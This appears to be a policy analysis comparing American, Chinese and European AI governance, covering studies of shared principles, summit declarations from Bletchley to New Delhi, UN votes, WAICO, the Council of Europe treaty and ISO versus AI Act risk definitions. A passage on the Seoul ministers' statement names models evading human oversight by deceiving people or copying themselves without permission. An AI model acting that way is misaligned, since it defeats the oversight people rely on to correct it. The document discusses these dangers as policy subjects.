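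They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding a risk or remedy in the same way. They rated it moderate if the countries shared some understanding but also differed in important respects, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
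| **Moderate** | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as labelling AI content; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects and testbeds |

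The principles overlap more on risks than on ways of governing AI, with at least moderate overlap on seven of the eight risks but only eight of the 13 ways of governing. The two ways of governing with strong overlap are among the least demanding, since a government gives up little by holding consultations or using AI to find flaws in software. Overlap was weak on liability and disclosure, which are harder to agree on because they determine who pays when AI causes harm and what a company has to reveal.

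Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate categories in detail, so they don't explain whether liability fell into the weak category because the two countries hold opposing views or because one of them hardly mentioned it. Opposing views would be a serious obstacle to a common rule, but a lack of attention from one country might not be an obstacle.

The moderate category also covers some large differences. For example, both countries had a form of AI registration, but Biden's 2023 order based it on computing power, while China bases it on a service's influence over the public. A popular Chinese chatbot that runs on a small model would have to register under the Chinese system but could fall far below the American threshold. Outside audits are another example. American companies had promised independent testing, partly because outsiders may find problems that remain after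 release, while Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, recommended a neutral third party for firms that could not do the evaluation themselves.

### How well the results have aged

Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked after the researchers had finished their analysis. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, while companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations. Siddiqui and colleagues included companies because they influence national policy and help to write standards. That is a fair reason, but it means that some of the overlap is between the American government and Chinese companies.

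The researchers did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, which shows how often two people working separately make the same choice, after allowing for chance. Without one, it is hard to know how many ratings other readers would change. If they moved two remedies from moderate to weak, most would be rated weak. The study also includes no EU documents, so it can't show whether European policy is closer to American or Chinese policy.

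The finding on reliability probably still holds, because the American definition came from NIST's risk framework, not from Biden's order, and the June 2026 national security memorandum also requires reliable AI. The finding on registration is more doubtful, because Washington has dropped Biden's reporting duty. Agreement on risks has probably grown. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence in the 2024 documents of Chinese concern about models evading human control, whereas TC260 now treats loss of control as a serious danger.

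### Misunderstanding or conflicting values

Shared aims may not have led to shared rules because the two sides misread each other. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that people underestimate how much misunderstanding damages trust and tend to overestimate the role of fundamental disagreement. They drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions.

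Privacy is one of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' main examples. Western commentators often assume that China has little interest in it, but in November 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps that failed to meet data privacy standards. Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and so miss the large differences between American and European privacy rules. Many Western accounts of China's social credit system described a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens, but scholars cited in the paper describe a collection of separate schemes, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that there may still be good reasons to worry about the system.

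Siddiqui and colleagues found that privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. This seems to count against this argument, but it is poor evidence of how much China values privacy. They looked for documents specifically about AI, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden agreement in neighbouring areas of law, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. The weak rating may therefore partly reflect where China puts its privacy rules.

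A bigger problem is that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues show that misunderstandings exist, but not that correcting them would change a government's position. Some mistrust comes from understanding the other side correctly. A Chinese official who reads the 2025 American Action Plan carefully will learn that Washington wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and a better translation won't make that official more trusting. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also concede that deep disagreements remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over how closely civilian and military work should be connected.

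For these remaining disagreements, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend, as Sunstein does, that people agree on practical rules even if their reasons differ. They also use the philosopher John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" and an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In Taylor's example, Buddhism and Western philosophy give very different importance to the human agent, yet people in both traditions can support the same human rights.

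They also consider Wong's (2009) objection that a norm acceptable to everybody may become too "thin" to have any moral content. They agree that this can happen, but argue that a norm is sturdier when several traditions each have their own substantial reasons for it. Wong's objection is still serious for a promise that AI will be "safe", but much less so for a rule against releasing a model that gives users a working recipe for nerve gas.

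Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) put more weight on deep differences in *How national narratives drive AI policy*. They argue that American, Chinese and European policies diverge partly because of underlying national narratives, and not only because of economic interests and technical disputes. These narratives are stories rooted in a country's history about who its people are and what part government should play in technology. Using case studies of pairs of powers, Yang and colleagues argue that competing narratives create tensions between two governments, which then hinder wider cooperation.

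According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, China's 2017 AI plan linked the technology to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which made AI part of a national mission and helped to justify central coordination. The commentary contrasts this with the Western habit of presenting AI as a set of risks. The British International Studies Association describes a study of 81 official American, Chinese and EU documents published between 2016 and mid-2023. The study argues that such narratives also affect how governments see their rivals and themselves.

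The problem with this explanation is that people can fit a national story to almost any policy after the fact. The explanation also accounts for lasting differences better than sudden changes. American AI policy changed sharply in January 2025 and again in June 2026, while the country's history and identity stayed much the same.

The two accounts lead to similar advice. Yang and colleagues would ideally like policymakers to understand one another's narratives, but as a more practical option they suggest cooperation in narrow technical areas where both sides need the same thing. Siddiqui and colleagues more specifically suggest talks on standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, through ISO or a new forum, limited to the safety of commercial products. Governments would discuss models with military or other national security uses separately.

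If these narrow agreements are possible without changing the narratives, then the narratives do not block them. The narratives could still block a broader agreement, such as one on what a chatbot may tell people about politics.

### The same objectives in a different order

Governments can also share a set of values and rank them differently. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, identifies six objectives:

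- preventing harm to health, safety, consumers and the environment
- protecting fundamental rights
- promoting innovation
- strengthening domestic industry
- managing the effects of AI on the economy and society
- protecting national security and digital sovereignty

CERRE finds all six objectives in every jurisdiction it examines, in different orders of priority. If so, the value differences are of a kind that negotiators can often handle, because a government can concede on an objective it cares less about in exchange for gains on one it cares more about. That trade isn't available to a government that rejects an objective altogether.

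The paper then separates what governments want from how they pursue it. A government can control AI directly through regulation, or it can influence how much power private companies hold, for example by enforcing competition law. China combines strong control with companies that serve the state's aims. In CERRE's view, the Trump administration moved towards the Chinese model with its 2025 Action Plan because it claimed more influence over the whole AI industry, including energy, chips, models and standards.

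The prospects for agreement got worse even as the two governments' methods became more alike, which is hard to explain if differences in approach are the main obstacle. CERRE describes American policy as more confrontational than before, with rivalry with China at its centre.

CERRE also considers whether a government wants common rules at all, and with whom, which lists of principles don't cover. China supports a global system under the UN but doesn't expressly call for the same rules everywhere. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have more reason than China or the United States to want common rules, because they depend heavily on foreign AI companies they can't control alone.

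The choice of documents affects some of these conclusions. CERRE relies heavily on China's economic plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the latest Five-Year Plan, and concludes that Beijing is not overly concerned about the harmful effects of AI. Someone who began with TC260's safety framework would probably reach a different conclusion.

Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian technology company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the CERRE project support or input, and Samsung also contributed. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents, and its advice doesn't clearly favour them. CERRE recommends that the EU aim for moderate state control and use competition enforcement to spread private power more widely. Large technology companies might like the moderate state control, but the largest probably wouldn't like the competition enforcement.

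### Whether countries fall into three models

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), used the national strategies of 56 countries to test whether the world divides into the three models that commentators often describe: an American one based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. If it did, negotiators could perhaps settle most questions by reconciling three positions.

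The researchers scored each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, the workforce and climate. They based the scores on the meaning of the text, so two countries could get similar scores even if they used different words. They then grouped countries with similar profiles.

The countries fell into four clusters, none of which matched the usual blocs. The United States was in the same cluster as Britain and Australia, but also Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. China was in a cluster with India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, among others. France and Germany shared a cluster with Saudi Arabia and South Korea, while Italy, Sweden and Denmark were in the United States' cluster. The fourth cluster contained five countries, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, whose strategies covered all eight themes only lightly.

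Antoine and Chalmers argue that the three familiar labels mix up two questions. "Innovation" describes what a government wants from AI, "regulation" describes how it governs AI, and "state-led" describes some of both. They also note that a country's position depends on the document chosen. For the United States, they used the 2025 Action Plan, and they say the administration's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have given the country a different position.

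The clusters are good evidence that national strategies don't fall neatly into three families, but they are a poor guide to what the law requires. Germany and Italy are in different clusters, yet companies in both must follow the same EU AI Act on high-risk systems, whatever themes each government emphasises. For an agreement on binding standards, the EU is one negotiating party, even if its members write very different strategies.

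Other studies group countries differently. Researchers at George Mason University used software to find recurring topics in AI policy documents. They grouped the United States, China, Germany, Japan and South Korea as countries with strong science and innovation, and found that the EU stood out for its regulation. Neither grouping is wrong, because the number of "models" researchers find depends largely on what they choose to measure.

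In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) counted how many governments had adopted each goal, method and principle in 74 national and three regional strategies, rather than looking for blocs. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the national strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 strategies put much emphasis on legislation and regulation. Fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity as a principle.

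Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence". Governments adopt the same general language but act on it in different ways or not at all. This is similar to the gap that Siddiqui and colleagues found between risks and remedies, and the similarity is more convincing because the two teams used different documents and methods.

There are differences within the EU on this measure too. Faveri and Bhasin found that member states mentioned human rights and national security as goals more often than the European Commission did, while most gave less attention to diversity and inclusion.

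The researchers recorded each item only as present or absent, so one sentence about human rights counted as much as a chapter. They also excluded strategies that were not in English. National security appeared as a goal in just 15 strategies, about a fifth of the total, but they point out that governments may cover it in separate defence documents. The figure may therefore understate how many governments see AI as a security matter.

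### Shared words and different meanings

Governments can promise "safety" equally often and mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure the difference in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They analysed American, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and calculated which words appeared near "safety", or *anquan* in Chinese, more often than chance would predict. Their scale runs from 0, for no connection, to 1, for two words that always appear together.

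The word most closely connected with safety was "health" in the EU texts (a score of 0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product that has to pass a check, the United States as a system that has to work well, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot overcome it.

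The evidence behind these scores is weaker than it looks. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window along each text and counted the windows in which each word appeared. A word used once normally appears in 15 successive windows, and they report a total of 15 for "robustness" in the American texts, so the main American result seems to rest on a single use of the word. The European result rests on far more data, but "health" and "safety" often appear together in a stock legal phrase, as in Article 1 of the AI Act. The Chinese result is more believable, because the broad meaning of *anquan* is also clear from the documents themselves.

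Guo and Zhang say that coordination fails because governments are not trying to regulate the same thing, rather than because they disagree over values. This distinction is hard to maintain, since a government that wants to protect health and one that wants to protect social order have different values. Guo and Zhang's conclusion that technical adjustment cannot help is also too strong, because governments can share a test for one danger without sharing a general idea of safety.

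Studies can also miss overlap, because governments can describe similar concerns in different words. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American AI companies worried about models that are very good at persuading people, while Chinese documents showed little recognition of "persuasion" as a dangerous capability. But China's registration rules single out services that can sway public opinion. The two sides might be able to agree on how to measure a model's ability to change people's minds, even if they disagreed about which opinions needed protecting. Likewise, Chinese evaluators classed hazardous chemicals with illegal content, while Biden's order classed them with weapons, but the different categories need not prevent the two countries from using a common test.

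Text analysis also cannot show whether a government means what it writes. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu asks whether calls for cooperation are sincere or are rhetoric that hides a growing technological divide. A government's conduct in negotiations is better evidence of its sincerity, but a domestic strategy does not record that conduct.

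Agreement on a goal can make a deal harder. Faveri and Bhasin found that 59 of the 74 national strategies they studied included the goal of becoming a leader in AI. They count this shared goal as convergence, but it also puts the governments in competition, because they cannot all come first.

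## Summit declarations and United Nations votes on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments that compete to lead in AI held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each summit produced at least one joint declaration. None of the declarations is legally binding, so signing committed a government to very little. Refusals are therefore more informative than signatures, because a government that turns down such a weak commitment probably objects to something.

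| Text | United States | China | European Union | Signatories | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29 | Possible "catastrophic" harm; developers responsible for safety testing |
| **Seoul leaders, May 2024** | Yes | No | Yes | 11 | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| **Seoul ministers, May 2024** | Yes | No | Yes | 28 | Plan to define "severe" risks and set thresholds |
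| **Paris, February 2025** | No | Yes | Yes | 60 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Yes | Yes | Yes | 89 | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

The totals count the EU and other international organisations as well as countries.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to discuss frontier models. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the most alarming language of the summit declarations. Participants saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned control problems, where a model does not do what people intend. China, the United States and the EU all accepted this wording, along with a reference to human rights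 and fundamental freedoms.

They promised much less action. Governments would identify shared risks and build their own policies, recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The declaration gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not ask them to submit models to anyone. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates this when it says the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. A government could sign without having a test of its own, let alone one it shared with other countries.

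Six months later in Seoul, governments tried to be more specific. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more technical statement, which comes closer to an AI safety standard than any other summit text. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit and to share datasets for evaluating models.

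China signed neither Seoul text. The phrase about democratic values may not explain this, because it appears only in the leaders' declaration, and CSIS notes that the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. MLex (2024) reported that China attended that meeting but did not join its agreements. The ministers' text did not mention democracy, and its language on human rights went little further than what China had accepted at Bletchley.

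The ministers' statement added a plan for thresholds, support for outside evaluations of frontier models, and a larger role for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test models. The leaders had already announced, without China, that they wanted these institutes to form a network of "key partners". China may have objected to the technical commitments, or to joining an arrangement that others had designed. Either seems more likely than a clash over values, though the wording alone isn't enough to be sure.

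### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and drew participants from more than 100 countries. The signatories did not mention catastrophic harm or dangerous capabilities in their statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), and they did not adopt the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they praised the first two summits and promised more work on "information integrity", which concerns false and misleading content.

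The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. American policy at the summits had changed within weeks of President Trump taking office. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram, 2025). He also warned them about cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that partnering with such states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

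The American position therefore combined a dispute about values, resistance to international authority and rivalry with China. It involved no technical disagreement, because the Paris statement contained no test or threshold.

Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with hard questions about national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also thought the text was too vague and had urged countries not to sign.

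Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, although that text was no clearer about governance and did not discuss national security. This suggests that those gaps were not the deciding reason for its refusal in Paris. Britain may have refused because it didn't want to separate itself from the United States. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, and the evidence that it was is circumstantial.

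### What the New Delhi declaration left out

The version of the declaration published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and "appropriate policy frameworks". The words "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not appear in the text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers mostly took note of voluntary projects, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

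Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors" but that none of these had reached the official outcome. It also describes separate voluntary commitments by AI companies to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Neither commitment deals with the severe risks discussed in Seoul.

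The United States signed the weaker New Delhi declaration, but the missing safety commitments probably weren't the reason. The Paris declaration had already dropped most of the language on frontier dangers, and the United States still refused to sign it. The changes after Paris better match the reported American objections. New Delhi's drafters left out human rights, gender equality, and the Paris declaration's support for the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. They also included a reference to "respecting national sovereignty".

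Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the diplomatic situation, as well as the text, had changed since Paris. India joined the American-led Pax Silica group during the summit, and the American delegation had come to promote exports of AI technology. Washington had good diplomatic reasons to support its host's declaration, whatever it thought of individual phrases.

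Officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its section on security is identical to the one in the final declaration, and the rest of the text changed only in small corrections. Last-minute bargaining therefore doesn't explain the weak wording. Either negotiators had weakened the text earlier, or India's first draft was already weak.

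Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Although he advised countries against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", his government then endorsed a declaration that was close to purely symbolic.

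In the same speech, Kratsios announced an American initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. So the administration can oppose global governance and still want other countries to use common technical standards, particularly if American companies have a large part in writing them.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

A week before the New Delhi summit, the United States opposed a UN scientific panel on AI in a recorded vote. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI in an annual report, and they have no regulatory power. At that August meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on another subject, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security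 Council Equitable Representation*, so fear of isolation probably doesn't explain why it let the AI resolution pass without a vote.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, but this time the United States asked for a vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China and the EU's member states supported them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote, so support for the panel was broad but not unanimous.

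The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on its core missions instead of trying to regulate "technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

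The American representative objected mainly to the UN's authority. She did not dispute the science, and the panel had not yet published any. She did not call any expert unqualified, whereas Ukraine's representative objected to a specific Russian nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. She also did not reject the UN's values, since she included human rights among its core missions. Her remark about economic and strategic competition does suggest rivalry, because a country that expects to win such a competition has reason to keep others from setting the terms.

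The vote is better evidence of American motives than the New Delhi signature, because the Assembly was deciding only whether to appoint a list of experts, and that decision contained no language on gender or climate for Washington to dislike. But the objection doesn't fit the panel well, since the panel only writes reports. The representative may have been more worried about what the UN would do with the reports. She also objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so it is unclear whether Washington would have accepted a different design.

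### Capacity and safety at the Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

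Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use and govern AI. A government can put it first and still consider safety important. A country with no engineers able to evaluate a model can't do much with a common safety test, so its officials may reasonably want the engineers first. Most UN members are developing countries, and China speaks to their concerns. During the February debate, China's representative asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

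The ranking therefore looks more like a difference in priorities than a conflict over whether AI should be safe. Negotiators might be able to trade one priority for the other, for example by offering training and equipment to countries that adopt a common test. A serious limit of the published result is that it combines all governments into one group, so it can't show whether American, Chinese and European officials ranked the subjects differently.

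The United States took part in the Dialogue despite having called it an overreach. Its representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's Roberto Viola emphasised independent science and warned against a race to the bottom (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

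The scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. It found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents could do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them were developing more slowly. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This weakens the American argument that the panel would regulate AI.

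Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy experts later that month. Participants thought views of the risks were converging across international forums, partly because of this report and the separate International AI Safety Report. But they said that distrust between the United States and China was limiting cooperation, and that the two countries might end up with different standards for AI agents. If they are right, growing agreement about the science will not by itself produce a common rule.

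### Two agreements with narrower memberships

China has also been building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. The United States and the EU did not join. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

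WAICO has no shared safety standard so far. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw it more as a display of diplomatic support than a set of clear commitments. Its membership doesn't divide neatly by values or alliance. Kazakhstan, one of its members, had joined Pax Silica only three weeks earlier. A government that wants chips from one power and open models from the other has good reason to join both.

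The Council of Europe's AI treaty is more openly based on shared values. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States under President Biden, Britain, Israel and several smaller European countries signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

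Unlike the summit declarations, the convention binds the countries that ratify it. They must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention contains no technical test, and each country decides how to carry out most of its duties. The convention does not cover national defence, largely exempts research and development, and lets countries exclude activities that protect their national security. Governments can apply the convention's rules to private companies or choose other suitable measures for them.

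These countries agreed on values in much stronger terms than the AI summits did, and put them in a treaty. But they left out military AI and gave themselves a lot of freedom over how to treat companies. Shared values may have made a binding text possible, but they did not lead to a common safety standard. Signing the convention, a public commitment to democracy and human rights, also did not stop Georgia from later joining WAICO, the organisation led by China.

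### Agreement on values or vague wording

Taken at face value, the summit texts show a fair amount of agreement. China accepted references to human rights at both Bletchley and Paris. The United States signed declarations in favor of trustworthy AI under both Biden and Trump, and the EU signed all of them. Governments with completely different values would probably have had more trouble agreeing on the wording.

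But signing a declaration is evidence of shared values only if a government with different values would find it hard to sign. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel. These governments disagree about a great deal, so their endorsements are little evidence of shared values. China's signature at Bletchley is also weak evidence, because the declaration gave it no reason to change its rules requiring chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which had taken effect less than three months earlier. Each country could go on interpreting human rights under its own law.

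Vague wording therefore better explains most of the apparent agreement on values. The Bletchley passage on cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control is an exception, because it names particular dangers. By signing the declaration, the three powers recognised that these dangers were possible and worth studying together. They did not agree on how much risk was acceptable or what to do when a model exceeded that level. The ministers in Seoul began to ask those questions, but China did not join them.

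The number of signatories rose as the texts became vaguer, but longer guest lists are a simpler explanation for the rise than countries' reluctance to sign precise wording. Britain limited its summit to about 30 countries, while France and India invited far more. A precise text might have attracted more support in Seoul if China had helped to draft it.

The declarations are also poor evidence about technical disagreements. Governments rarely argue over how to measure something until a rule requires them to measure it, and most of these texts required nothing. Technical disputes could therefore still arise in negotiations over an actual standard, even though they were absent from the summits.

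### Autonomous weapons and the question of legal force

Governments have also put off deciding whether rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, will be legally binding. Talks began in Geneva in 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, and that experts have two years to draft the text, whose legal force is still undecided. It also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

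Postponing the question of whether restrictions will be binding lets drafting begin, but it may make the outcome harder to interpret. Governments can accept strict language more easily when they expect it to be voluntary. If they later agree on which weapons to restrict but refuse to make the restrictions binding, disagreements over values or definitions will not fully explain the refusal. The governments may fear that rivals would cheat, or may want to keep the weapons.

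## ISO standards and the European standards for the AI Act

Standards committees can put off the question of legal force more easily than diplomats can, because their documents are voluntary. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. National standards bodies from the United States, China and Europe vote in it, and it has published common texts while their governments argued over summit declarations. European standards bodies have adopted several of these texts. But the European Commission found the best known of them, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act.

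### What SC 42 has published

The national bodies vote on a project more than once, first on whether to start it and later on successive drafts. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, lists projects at several stages. Early in 2026, the committee had just approved a project on evaluating large language models. Members were voting on whether to start another on how people and machines work as a team, and a document on measuring the robustness of neural networks was in its final ballot.

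Three of SC 42's finished standards come up most often in debates about the AI Act. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines AI concepts and terms. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, sets requirements that outside auditors can check a company against. None of the three limits how often an AI system may fail or how unequally it may treat people, so a national body could vote for all of them without accepting any such limit.

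Europe usually starts from international texts. The European Commission's FAQ explains that the Vienna agreement between ISO and the European body CEN allows Europe to adopt an ISO standard in full. ETUC's June 2025 newsletter lists the terminology standard as a European standard since 2023 and the risk guidance since 2024. European bodies then held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which closed in February 2026. BSI, Britain's national standards body, now calls it "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001" in *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), where EN marks a European standard.

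Adoption of this kind doesn't make a text a harmonised standard under the AI Act. When the European bodies held their enquiry, ISO/IEC 42001 was not a candidate to become one, and the bodies were writing a separate standard for that purpose.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO's general definition of risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are normally those of the organisation doing the assessment. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under ISO's definition, a company's risks can include missing a sales target, even if nobody would be hurt. A possible injury to a customer is a risk under the Act whether or not it would reduce the company's sales.

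*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), says new standards are needed mainly because existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act requires protection for the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Commission applied the same reasoning to ISO/IEC 42001. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that the ISO standard and the Act are based on fundamentally different understandings of risk, and that their management systems serve different purposes.

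ISO also uses a definition of risk similar to the AI Act's. Its guide for people who write safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO's members have therefore not rejected the European idea of risk, although the difference in definitions looks like a clash of values. SC 42 was writing about how organisations run themselves, so it took the definition that ISO uses for that purpose. ISO's safety work did not cover fundamental rights, and the JRC advised drafters to take product safety standards as a model and add those rights.

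The JRC also had objections that have little to do with values. It wanted standards about products, while much of the ISO/IEC work is about organisations. It pointed out that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including generative AI, and that companies cannot gain a presumption of compliance by following a document that contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it would have been ruled out whatever definition of risk it used. The definition mattered more for ISO/IEC 42001, which does contain requirements. Even with a different definition, the Commission might still have asked for something else because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on the organisation.

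The European committee on AI standards, JTC 21, has developed a standard on event logging jointly with SC 42, which leads the work. But according to ETUC's September 2024 newsletter, JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context". Engineers can agree on what a log should record without agreeing on which harms matter most, but a risk standard for the AI Act has to deal with those harms. Misunderstanding between the two committees is unlikely to explain the decision, because in 2024 the secretary of JTC 21, Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards, was also a convenor in SC 42.

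### A recruitment tool that rejects more qualified women

Suppose a large employer builds an AI tool to screen job applications. It tests the tool on 10,000 qualified men and 10,000 qualified women, and the tool rejects 20 per cent of the men and 23 per cent of the women. At the men's rejection rate, 300 more women would have got through.

The employer wants to fill 500 vacancies quickly, keep its costs down and avoid lawsuits. The tool still passes 15,700 qualified people, which is more than enough. Managers put the chance of a discrimination lawsuit at 2 per cent a year and its cost at €1 million, an expected cost of €20,000 a year, or €100,000 over five years. Retraining the tool would cost €150,000, so they record the gap, assign someone to monitor it, and accept the risk.

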